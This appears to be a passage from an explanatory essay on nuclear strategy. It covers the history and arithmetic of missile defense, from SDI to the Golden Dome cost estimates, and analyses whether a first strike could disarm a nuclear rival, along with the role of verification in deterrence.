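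Lasers were attractive because their beams travel at the speed of light. A laser in orbit might reach a missile thousands of miles away, so fairly few stations could cover the Soviet Union. SDI's researchers studied chemical lasers, particle beams, and ground-based lasers that would bounce their light off mirrors in space. Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. But X-rays cannot travel far through air, so a missile whose engines burned out low enough would be safe.

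The American Physical Society asked a group of physicists, several of them from weapons laboratories, to assess these ideas using classified information. Their 1987 report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, found that the candidate weapons needed to improve at least 100-fold in power and beam quality, and some by much more, before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defense. The group thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

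Paul Nitze, who had led the team that wrote NSC 68, was advising Reagan on arms control. In February 1985 he set out two tests that even a working missile defense would have to pass. It had to be survivable, because otherwise it would invite an attack on itself. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding defenses must cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them. Reagan adopted both tests as policy a few months later.

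The criteria applied the lessons of the 1960s. A system that failed the first would have the same problem as Safeguard's radars, and one that failed the second would have a cost-exchange ratio above one. Large laser stations seemed likely to fail both. They would be expensive and fragile, and they would follow predictable orbits. An attacker could shoot at them with rockets or explode a nuclear weapon nearby.

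Because lasers were so far off, SDI's managers turned to orbiting rockets that would collide with missiles. The air force had begun studying this idea in 1961 in a program called BAMBI, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a report by the think tank FPRI. SDI's first design put several interceptors on each of a few hundred large satellites, which again gave the attacker a small number of valuable targets.

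Physicists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed dividing the system into thousands of small satellites called Brilliant Pebbles. Each would carry one interceptor and its own sensors, so it could detect a launch and aim without help from other satellites. Losing a few would do little harm. Brilliant Pebbles did better on Nitze's first test than any earlier space-based design, but it still needed a great many satellites to have a few in range at the right moment. The Soviet Union collapsed before the United States could build the system, and the Clinton administration canceled it in 1993. By then, SDI had spent about $30 billion without deploying anything.

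The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) still affected diplomacy. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks ended without a deal. SDI had become the main obstacle to disarmament even though the defense did not exist. American physicists would soon find that it was decades from readiness, if it was possible at all. SDI's supporters reply that it also helped persuade Gorbachev to negotiate.

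### Why most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above North Korea. At any moment, most of a constellation is over oceans or other countries, and few of its satellites are useful.

Suppose a missile burns for four minutes, and the defense needs one minute to detect it and decide to fire. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometers per second then has three minutes, enough to cover 720 kilometers. A circle with that radius covers about 1/300 of the Earth's surface. If the satellites are spread evenly, the defender needs about 300 of them to have one in range. (This ignores the time an interceptor needs to reach full speed, and the fact that the defender can choose orbits that pass over North Korea more often.)

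If the missile burns for only three minutes, the interceptor has two minutes to fly. Its reach falls by a third, to 480 kilometers, and the area it covers falls by more than half. The defender then needs about 700 satellites for each one in range. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) also found in the FPRI study that burn time is a key factor in the size and cost of a constellation. Solid-fuel missiles tend to burn faster than liquid-fuel ones, and North Korea has been moving to solid fuel.

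Putting more interceptors on each satellite does not solve the coverage problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* explains that when one interceptor is out of range, so are all the others on the same satellite.

The attacker can take advantage of the geometry by launching many missiles together from one area. If ten satellites are in range, it can launch eleven missiles. One more missile may force the defender to add hundreds of satellites. The attacker can also shoot down the satellites that are about to pass overhead and launch through the gap.

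Interceptors based on land, ships or aircraft can stay near the launch site only if the attacker's territory is small or accessible. The American Physical Society also studied these interceptors in a 2003 report and found boost-phase defense virtually impossible in all but a few limited circumstances, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003).

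### The interceptors in Alaska and California

The current US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is designed to intercept missiles in space after their engines have burned out. In 1999, Congress limited its purpose to stopping a small attack, such as a few missiles from North Korea or an accidental launch by Russia or China. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build it and placed the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. There are now 44, most in Alaska and the rest in California, and an attack of even moderate size would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

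From 1999 through 2023, the interceptors destroyed their targets in 12 of about 20 tests. They missed three times in a row between 2010 and 2013, then hit in each of the next four tests. One of those four, in 2017, was the first test against a target as fast as an intercontinental missile. This is real progress in a hard task, since the interceptor and its target approach each other many times faster than a rifle bullet.

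A commander would probably fire about four interceptors at each warhead. If each had a 60 percent chance of hitting, and the misses were independent, at least one would hit 97 percent of the time. In 2017, President Trump told an interviewer that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97 percent of the time. But the misses might not be independent, because a good decoy could make all four miss. At four shots per target, the interceptors would also run out after 11 targets, whether those were warheads or decoys.

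The tests are a poor guide to how often this would happen. Testers have usually known when the target would fly and what it would look like, and critics say the decoys were easier to tell from the warhead than an enemy's would be. In 1999, American intelligence agencies expected countries such as North Korea to be able to use simple balloons and chaff by the time they flight-tested their missiles. Outsiders don't know how good North Korea's decoys are, and North Korea may not know either, because it has not tested its long-range missiles on a normal path across the Pacific.

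In a 2025 study, the American Physical Society examined whether current or proposed systems could stop either one North Korean intercontinental missile or a salvo of ten. It assumed that no missile would carry multiple warheads or a maneuvering warhead, which made the defense's task easier. It still judged that American capabilities were low and would probably remain so for the next 15 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* summarizes the finding as allowing for some capability against the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

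Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done much better. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly destroys 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it fires at. But those rockets are slower, carry conventional explosives and rarely come with decoys. The one or two in ten that get through can each damage a building, while the American Physical Society estimated that one nuclear warhead over a large American city could kill a million people.

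### Golden Dome and the $1.2 trillion estimate

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to build a shield against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. The plan, now called Golden Dome, revives the idea of using orbiting interceptors to hit missiles in their boost phase. Trump first put the price at $175 billion, and the Pentagon has since raised it to $185 billion.

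The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that advises Congress, published a much higher figure in May 2026. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion to develop, build and operate for 20 years. The Pentagon had not released its design, so CBO invented a plausible one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes its four layers:

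| Layer | Size | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiting interceptors | 7,800 satellites | Up to 10 intercontinental missiles launched almost together, and hypersonic gliders |
| Upper ground layer | 3 sites with 60 interceptors each | Intercontinental missiles in space |
| Lower ground layer | 4 sites with 48 interceptors each | Intercontinental missiles and gliders |
| Regional layer | 35 sites | Missiles that get through, including cruise missiles |

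The orbiting layer accounts for $743 billion of the total because it needs so many satellites, according to CBO calculations quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The satellites must orbit no more than 300 to 500 kilometers up to reach a missile in time. To take two shots at each of ten missiles, the defense needs 20 satellites in range, which requires 7,800 in orbit. That is 390 in orbit for each one in range, close to the rough calculation above.

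Thin air at that height also drags the satellites down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would save little, because CBO already assumed a low launch price and launches made up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost.

These figures imply spending about $74 billion for each missile the layer could engage at once. If an adversary could add a missile and keep it ready for 20 years for $500 million, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 150 to 1. This comparison is a little unfair to the defense, since the satellites could engage more missiles if they were launched hours apart or from widely separated places, but the attacker chooses when and where to launch. Engaging a missile also only means shooting at it, and some shots would miss.

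General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says that such estimates are "not estimating what I'm building." CBO's analysts partly agree. One of them, David Mosher, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that nobody could have priced the real system because nobody knew what it was. Cheaper satellites would lower the cost but wouldn't change the orbits, so any design based on rockets in low orbit would still need many times as many interceptors as it expects to use.

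Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports that Guetlein has told Congress he will not put boost-phase interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. Without them, CBO's system would cost $448 billion. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, argues for dropping them now. He says more prototypes aren't needed to find out whether they scale, because it is already clear from orbital mechanics that they don't. Ground-based interceptors always stay in position, so a defender needs only a few more of them for each additional warhead, rather than the hundreds needed in orbit.

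Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. It received $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a majority in Congress pass spending without the opposition's votes. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted $17.1 billion of its $17.5 billion request for fiscal year 2027 to come the same way. Congress has not passed the necessary bill, and Republicans have little time left to do so before they lose their majorities in January 2027.

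Senators also have doubts about the program itself. At a September hearing, Angus King of Maine asked whom it would protect and whom it would not (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). In November, a Republican-led committee cut the request and warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

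Golden Dome's deputy director said that month that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Days later the White House asked Congress for $5 billion in the next temporary spending bill, and said that without it the program could not continue production already under way. The current temporary bill expires on 11 December.

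### The case for a limited defense

Many supporters of missile defense do not expect a perfect shield. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defenses discourage attacks and give leaders more time and options in a crisis. If a single North Korean missile were headed for Seattle, a president with interceptors could try to stop it before deciding whether to kill millions of Koreans in return.

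A limited defense also makes small attacks harder to plan. Suppose it stops each warhead 60 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to be 90 percent sure of hitting one city must send five warheads instead of one. The attacker can no longer be confident that a single missile fired as a warning will arrive, and a salvo of five is much more likely to bring full retaliation. An attacker who does not know how good the defense is may have to send even more. This is the strongest argument for the existing system because it holds even if the defense is mediocre.

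This is a weaker argument for Golden Dome at its full price. CBO found that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm even a $1.2 trillion system, and warned that a defense able to deter small attacks might encourage an adversary to launch a large one. North Korea might build more missiles or better decoys. Russia and China already have enough missiles to get through, but CBO thought they might still add more to make sure they could.

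Since 2002, most American administrations have tried to avoid that reaction by aiming defenses only at small forces. *Defending America* (David Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that this restraint rested on a mistaken belief that Russia and China would become more cooperative. Congress dropped the word "limited" from the official goal in 2016, and Golden Dome openly abandons the policy.

A defense that works even moderately well would still make the United States and North Korea less equal. In the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*, it lowers *p*, the chance that retaliation arrives. How much this matters depends on whether a president would trust the defense. North Korea has about 50 warheads and, with enough long-range missiles, could try to exhaust the 44 interceptors. A president thinking of invading would also have to risk several cities on the assumption that North Korea's decoys don't work. For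 Russia and China, the more realistic fear is that American interceptors would only have to stop the few missiles left after an American first strike.

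## Whether a first strike could disarm a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons do not equalize power if a strong state can destroy a weak one's entire arsenal in a first strike. A state has nuclear primacy if it can disarm a nuclear rival without suffering serious retaliation.

Governments protect their nuclear weapons in three ways, which Lieber and Press (2017) call hardening, concealment and redundancy. They put missiles in reinforced silos, hide them on trucks and submarines, and build more than an attacker can easily destroy. An attacker needs accuracy to destroy the silos, information to find the hidden missiles, and a great many warheads to overcome redundancy.

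### The arithmetic of destroying silos

A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground. An attacker usually knows where it is, but has to hit very close to destroy it. The lethal radius *L* is the distance within which an explosion of a given size does so. As with LeMay's bombers, *C* is the average error, or circular error probable, within which half the warheads land. The same formula gives the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo:

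*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*L*/*C*)²)

A warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target if its lethal radius equals its average error, and about a 94 percent chance if the radius is twice the error. Accuracy matters much more than yield. Halving the error doubles the ratio of radius to error, but achieving the same ratio with a bigger explosion would take about eight times the yield.

Suppose an attacker with a ratio of 2 fires two warheads at each of 300 silos. Each silo has a 6.25 percent chance of surviving one shot and a 0.39 percent chance of surviving both, so on average about one silo survives. The attacker has a 31 percent chance of destroying all 300. These figures assume that every missile works, and the attacker does much worse if some fail.

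| Share of missiles that work | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after two shots at each | Silos left after three shots at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 84% | 7 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 75% | 19 | 5 |

Destroying 299 of a rival's 300 missile silos would be an extraordinary military success, but the last silo might hold a missile with ten warheads, enough to strike ten cities. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war could not ignore that missile, even though a general could ignore so small a remaining force in a conventional battle.

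### Why mobile weapons are a different problem

A truck carrying a missile is easy to destroy if the attacker knows where it is, but it can move after the attacker locates it. Suppose a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometers, and a launcher leaves its base at 40 kilometers per hour. After half an hour, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of the base. Covering that circle would take about 16 warheads. After two hours it would take about 256, so an attacker with a thousand warheads could cover the possible positions of only about four launchers.

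Heavy launchers cannot drive just anywhere, so roads narrow the search. An attacker who could watch a launcher until the warhead arrived, and correct the warhead's aim in flight, would need only one or two warheads. The same is true of submarines, though they have far more room to hide.

Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because a hidden force may become vulnerable almost overnight if a rival finds a new way to track it, possibly without its owner knowing. A silo becomes vulnerable more gradually as missiles improve, and its owner can estimate by how much.

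### From Berlin to multiple warheads

In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff outlined a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range forces. American satellites had recently shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, and most of their bombers were not on alert. The plan would have sent about 55 bombers, flying low to avoid radar, against 88 aiming points. Kaysen thought it might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, far fewer than the existing war plan would have. But the planners could not promise to destroy every Soviet weapon, and a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans.

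In 1963, Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs whether a disarming strike on the Soviet Union was still possible. According to Lieber and Press's reply to critics in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), this was his key question as he explored his nuclear options, and a briefing on the war plans that September showed that such a strike was no longer possible. By then the Soviet Union had more missiles and was putting them in silos.

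Missiles with several independently aimed warheads made silos look vulnerable again. If each missile carries one warhead and the attacker needs two per silo, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can attack five silos. In the 1970s the United States had about 1,050 silos, and American officials warned that new Soviet missiles might carry a total of around 7,000 large, accurate warheads, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even if the Soviets had destroyed every silo, American submarines at sea could have retaliated.

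An attacker could also use only a limited number of those warheads against one silo. The first explosion can destroy or deflect other warheads arriving within three to five seconds. After six to eight seconds, the dust it throws up starts to form a cloud that can destroy any warhead flying through it, and the cloud takes about 20 minutes to settle. Because of this effect, which planners call fratricide, an attacker had time to use roughly two warheads per silo, so a large surplus could not make up for poor accuracy.

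### The hunt for Soviet submarines

The United States started laying hydrophones on the seabed in the 1950s. Computers on shore picked out the sound of Soviet submarines from ocean noise, and aircraft and attack submarines then went to find them. From the late 1960s, better sonar and computers let American attack submarines follow Soviet missile submarines for long periods. At times they trailed every one on patrol, from port to sea and back.

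Brendan Green and Austin Long, whom Lieber and Press cite, argue that such tracking made Soviet second-strike forces far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. The Soviet navy took several years, until the late 1960s, to discover the extent of the problem, and then needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It eventually kept its submarines in protected waters near the Soviet coast, where American forces had more trouble reaching them.

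Green and Long also found that the United States had important successes tracking mobile missiles on land. The public evidence for this is thinner. In 1985 an American intelligence official said that the new mobile SS-25 could be hidden in the countryside and was difficult to track and target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces*. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition controlled the air but could not confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher in Iraq.

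The submarine record is strong evidence against Waltz's view that a deterrent is easy to keep safe, because even the Soviet Union, a superpower, failed for years to keep its submarines from being followed. But following submarines in peacetime is easier than sinking all of them at nearly the same moment, before any can fire. The Soviet Union also had silos and bombers, so sinking every submarine would not have disarmed it.

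### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

After the Cold War, Russia's forces shrank while American missiles became more accurate. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, concluded that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the older name for mutual vulnerability.) In their model, a surprise attack using 2,890 warheads against 799 targets could destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces.

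In their 2006 model of a U.S. first strike, Lieber and Press assumed that Russia was at its peacetime level of alert, with its submarines in port, its bombers on a few airfields and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. They also assumed that Russia would launch no missiles before the first American warheads arrived. These assumptions were less far-fetched at the time than they sound, because Russian missile submarines rarely went on patrol and the country's early-warning system had gaps.

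The political scientist James Wirtz thought these assumptions settled the result in advance. In peacetime, an American president might be able to launch such an attack but would have no reason to. In a crisis the president might have a reason, but Russia could remove the opportunity by sending a few submarines to sea and moving some mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Lieber and Press answered that Russia's crews were losing the skills needed to evade American hunters, so going on alert might not protect the force for much longer. They added that China's force was too small and weak for an alert to help it much.

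Wirtz also doubted that the attack would spare enough civilians to look like a limited operation. Based on an earlier study of a larger American attack, he expected this one to kill or injure about 25 million Russians. The same study estimated that 100 surviving one-megaton Soviet warheads could have promptly killed 25 to 66 million people if they had hit American cities.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian forces, argued in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that factual errors undermined the study's conclusion. Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006) reports that commentators in Russia also attacked its logic and methods, and that many speculated about why it had been published. The model is useful for showing how vulnerable Russia had let its forces become. It is weak evidence that a president could have relied on such an attack, because it left out the most important factor, the chance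 that Russia would have warning.

### Better missiles and better sensors

Lieber and Press argued more broadly in 2017 that computers were making both hardening and concealment less reliable. They compared how American missiles would perform against a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the silo, 1985 | Chance of destroying the silo, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
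| Warhead on a land-based Minuteman missile | 54% | 74% |
| Largest warhead on a submarine missile | 9% | 80% |

The Minuteman improved because its average error fell from 183 to 120 meters. The formula gives both kill probabilities if the lethal radius is about 235 meters and 80 percent of missiles work. The change at sea matters more, because submarines can fire from close to the target and leave the victim less time to react. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same authors, gives a submarine-launched warhead a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, probably because it assumes a more reliable missile.

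In 1985, firing two Minuteman warheads at each of 200 silos would have left 42 intact. In 2017, firing two of the largest submarine-launched warheads at each silo would be expected to leave none, if 90 percent of missiles worked and crews could quickly replace those that failed soon after launch. Without replacements, it would take three warheads per silo. Dust from one warhead's explosion would be less of a problem for the next warhead than before, because few working warheads would now miss, and those that malfunction usually don't explode near the target.

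"None" here is a rounded average. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, firing three at each of 200 silos still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one silo survives. The result also depends on how hard the silos are. NRDC calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion would severely damage the hardest Russian silos only within 137 meters. A working Minuteman warhead of similar size would have only about a 60 percent chance of doing that much damage, and two per silo would leave about one silo in six.

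Lieber and Press studied a search of North Korea's roads for mobile missiles. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, and newer data processing can pick out moving vehicles. If the United States and its allies shared their satellites, one might pass within useful range every 24 minutes and see, on average, 90 percent of the roads. Four drones circling outside North Korea's borders could watch 54 percent continuously. Adding four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle, would raise coverage to 97 percent.

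The searchers might still find fewer than 97 percent of the launchers, because they would have to tell a launcher from an ordinary truck or a decoy and could not see one in a tunnel. The drones would also have to survive North Korea's air defenses. Jan Ludvik, an otherwise sympathetic reviewer, pointed out in *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) that the North Korean results do not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China. He added that the submarine evidence dates from the Cold War, so it cannot show how vulnerable today's submarines are.

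Accuracy could also make an attack less deadly to civilians. To destroy a silo, a large weapon has to explode so low that it sucks up debris and spreads radioactive fallout. A much smaller weapon can explode high enough to avoid this and still destroy the silo, if it is accurate enough. Lieber and Press modeled strikes on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. In their model, ten 455-kiloton warheads killed millions of people across the peninsula, while twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs killed vastly fewer, as long as the sites were outside cities. A president might therefore be less reluctant to order such an attack, though some of the rival's weapons could still survive it.

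### What an attacker could not count on

Submarine missiles fired from nearby may arrive in 10 or 15 minutes, but a country that detects them in time could fire its own missiles before they land, which is called launching under attack. This saves missiles whose silos no amount of concrete could protect, and the attacker cannot be sure the other side won't do it. But it leaves leaders only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

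The attacker might try to kill the enemy's leaders or cut their communications so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. If this worked, it would be easier than destroying every launcher. But the victim can prepare by authorizing officers in advance to launch or by building backup systems, and the attack could then trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent. The Soviet Union built a backup system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders by rocket if normal communications failed. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, warned that growing threats to command systems may push states into risky steps of this kind.

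As with interceptors, the shots are not independent, because one mistake could affect them all. For example, American and Soviet missiles would have flown over the Arctic, but test missiles took other routes, so a small error in mapping gravity might have pushed every warhead off target in the same direction. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that cuts each warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 94 to 50 percent. An attack with two warheads on each of 300 silos would usually leave about one silo intact, but one time in twenty it would leave about 75.

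Leitenberg (2026), in a study written in 1985, discussed such limits and surveyed more than 40 models of a nuclear exchange between the superpowers. He noted that these limits would weaken a Soviet attack as much as an American one, so more American missiles would survive than the simple calculations suggested. Scientific American's *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) raised the same problem for claims that American silos were vulnerable.

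No leader can rehearse a whole first strike. Crews can test a missile, track a submarine or practice finding missile trucks, but nobody has ever fired hundreds of missiles at once against an enemy trying to hide and shoot back. Air forces in earlier wars learned from their mistakes over many raids, as the defenders of London did against the V-1, but a leader whose first strike went wrong would not get a second attempt.

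### How much uncertainty is enough to deter?

Tom Sauer, another critic of the 2006 model, argued that a single accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough for deterrence, because no American interest in the foreseeable future would be worth losing a major city. On this view, even a very good first-strike force has little value. Lieber and Press replied that governments had taken bigger gambles in both world wars. They added that in the 1950s the United States planned a massive nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent, even though its leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation.

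The world wars are weak evidence because most of the leaders involved hoped for a quick victory or thought they had little choice. The plans of the 1950s are better evidence because the planners knew what nuclear weapons could do. But they were planning for a war that seemed about to start anyway. Their plans suggest that a small risk of retaliation may fail to deter a government that already expects a catastrophe, which is much the same exception Waltz allowed. Ludvik found that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one had ever ended in a disarming strike. He attributed this mostly to fear of conventional war, along with alliances, norms and geography.

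### Russia and China now

Russia is less vulnerable to a first strike than it was in 2006. It has replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles and built new submarines and warning satellites. In 2025 it had about 330 land-based intercontinental missiles, roughly 130 in silos and the rest on trucks, and 12 missile submarines. An American attack would have to find the trucks and the submarines at sea, and destroy the silos before Russia launched from them. Russia's weak point is still its peacetime routine. Both Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, according to pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so a complete surprise attack could catch many of them at known locations.

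China has changed more. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found three fields of new missile silos in northern and western China, with about 320 silos in all. The Pentagon reported in late 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. An attacker who can't tell which silos are full has to hit them all. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640, about 40 percent of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the last arms treaty allowed the United States. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, about three silos would survive.

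China's silos are in fixed, known places, so they are safest if China can launch on warning. It has been building the satellites and radars to do that. Its mobile missiles give it a second kind of protection. In 2017, Lieber and Press considered China's submarines too noisy to be safe and cited predictions that fixing this would take decades. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023), they expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years. They also cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

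New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving neither country under a binding limit on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had suspended inspections under the treaty in 2023, though Lieber and Press wrote that spring that both sides still appeared to be keeping to its main limits. President Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year, but President Trump called for a new treaty instead.

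Both countries can add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they can build new missiles. Adding warheads would help an attacker, who could aim more of them at each silo or cover Russia and China at once. It would also help the victim, since each surviving missile could hit more targets and submarines carrying more warheads would be no easier to find. The change would therefore probably affect the prospects of a disarming strike less than the size of the arsenals, unless only one side adds warheads.

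### A condition that takes work

American and Soviet leaders never fully accepted that they would always be vulnerable to each other. Milne (2017) found in *Hope Springs Eternal* that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but both governments kept looking for ways to escape it. Njolstad dates the period when supporters of mutual vulnerability dominated American policy to about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis. At least some of the competition was necessary, because the Soviet Union had to change how it operated its submarines to keep them safe.

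Events since 2006 support the same conclusion. Lieber and Press predicted that the balance would keep shifting toward the United States. It has not done so with Russia or China, because both rebuilt their forces, a response that Lieber and Press had warned American improvements might provoke. Mutual vulnerability between large, rich states therefore seems to require upkeep, which they can usually afford.

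It is less clear that a small state can afford to protect its arsenal from a first strike. Lieber and Press expect states hunting for a rival's weapons to win more often, because they are richer and because a state that avoids one danger often increases another. For example, a launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to find but may not receive an order to fire. Critics who wrote to the American Physical Society in 2018 were not persuaded, because Lieber and Press had not compared progress in hunting with improvements in hiding. Jammers and anti-satellite weapons are improving too, and decoys are often cheap.

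Exercises could help settle this. The United States could send its own mobile launchers or submarines to hide, give its best hunters only the information they would have about an enemy, and count how many the hunters could track at once. If one or two in ten usually escaped, even a small force could remain a serious deterrent with modest effort. If the hunters regularly tracked all of them for days, a force would have to keep improving to survive, and North Korea would be in much more danger than Russia or China. The United States has probably run such exercises, but the results are secret, so a weaker state has to guess how safe its weapons are.

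## Why a deterrent has to be seen and traced

Secrecy protects a nuclear force, but it can also stop the force from deterring anyone. Fear of retaliation deters a government only if it believes that its target's weapons work, that enough of them would survive an attack, and that the target would know whom to punish. These beliefs affect the government's estimate of *p*, the chance of retaliation, in the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*.

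In the earlier example of a large state and its small neighbor, a 10 percent chance of retaliation made an attack a bad bet, but a chance below 4 percent did not. If the large state's leaders think there is only a 30 percent chance that the neighbor's bombs are real, their estimate of the chance of retaliation drops from 10 percent to 3 percent and they attack, even if the neighbor does have working bombs. The estimate drops just as far if they are sure the bombs are real but think they have a 70 percent chance of striking anonymously.

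### Proof that the bomb works

The United States proved it had a working nuclear weapon when it bombed Hiroshima with a type of bomb that nobody had tested. The bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, a mechanism so simple that the designers were confident it would work. The next year the United States exploded two plutonium bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of foreign observers, including Soviet ones.

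One of those observers was at the Soviet test site on 29 August 1949. Invention and Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the Soviet program, telephoned the observer straight after the explosion and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" It did, but the Soviet government did not announce the test. According to the National Security Archive, it wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own program. The Soviet Union had also just used its only bomb, so an announcement would have drawn attention to its program before it could retaliate.

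The American air force found out anyway. Its weather planes carried filter papers that caught dust from the upper air, and on 3 September a WB-29 flying from Japan to Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes this as the 112th alert from the American detection system. The first 111 were false alarms. Chemists found fresh products of nuclear fission in the dust and could estimate the date of the explosion because those products decay at different, known rates.

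On 23 September 1949, Truman said there was evidence that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." (Truman Library, 1949). He did not call it a bomb. The Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949) reported that Secretary of State Dean Acheson would say only that he assumed Russia had a weapon which exploded. According to History News Network, the White House wanted to announce the test before Moscow could boast about it, and the news apparently shocked Soviet leaders, who had not known that the Americans could detect it.

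Thermonuclear tests made a stronger impression. Holloway writes that a report on the 1952 American test troubled Eisenhower. In March 1954 Winston Churchill wrote to him that four or five of the new bombs would reportedly obliterate several million people in London. Three days later the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. At the 1955 Geneva summit, Eisenhower warned the Soviet leaders about fallout, and Nikita Khrushchev went home encouraged that his enemies probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them. Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s each leader knew that nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others knew it. The leaders could not have reached that shared understanding if the tests had been secret.

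### Counting missiles from space

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his presidential campaign. The United States could not check how many missiles the Soviets had, because its U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country before May 1960, when Soviet air defenses shot one down and the flights ended.

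In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

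The photographs ended the scare, but they also showed how vulnerable the Soviet force was, which made Kaysen's plan for a first strike conceivable. A small, exposed arsenal may be safer while its enemies overestimate it.

A retaliatory force therefore has to be easy to count but hard to find. Submarines suit this well, because satellites can photograph them in the shipyard but can't track them once they dive. Mobile missiles needed a special arrangement, so the START treaty of 1991 let each superpower ask the other to open the roofs of its missile garages and leave the launchers in view for several hours while satellites counted them. Afterward, the crews could drive the launchers away and hide them.

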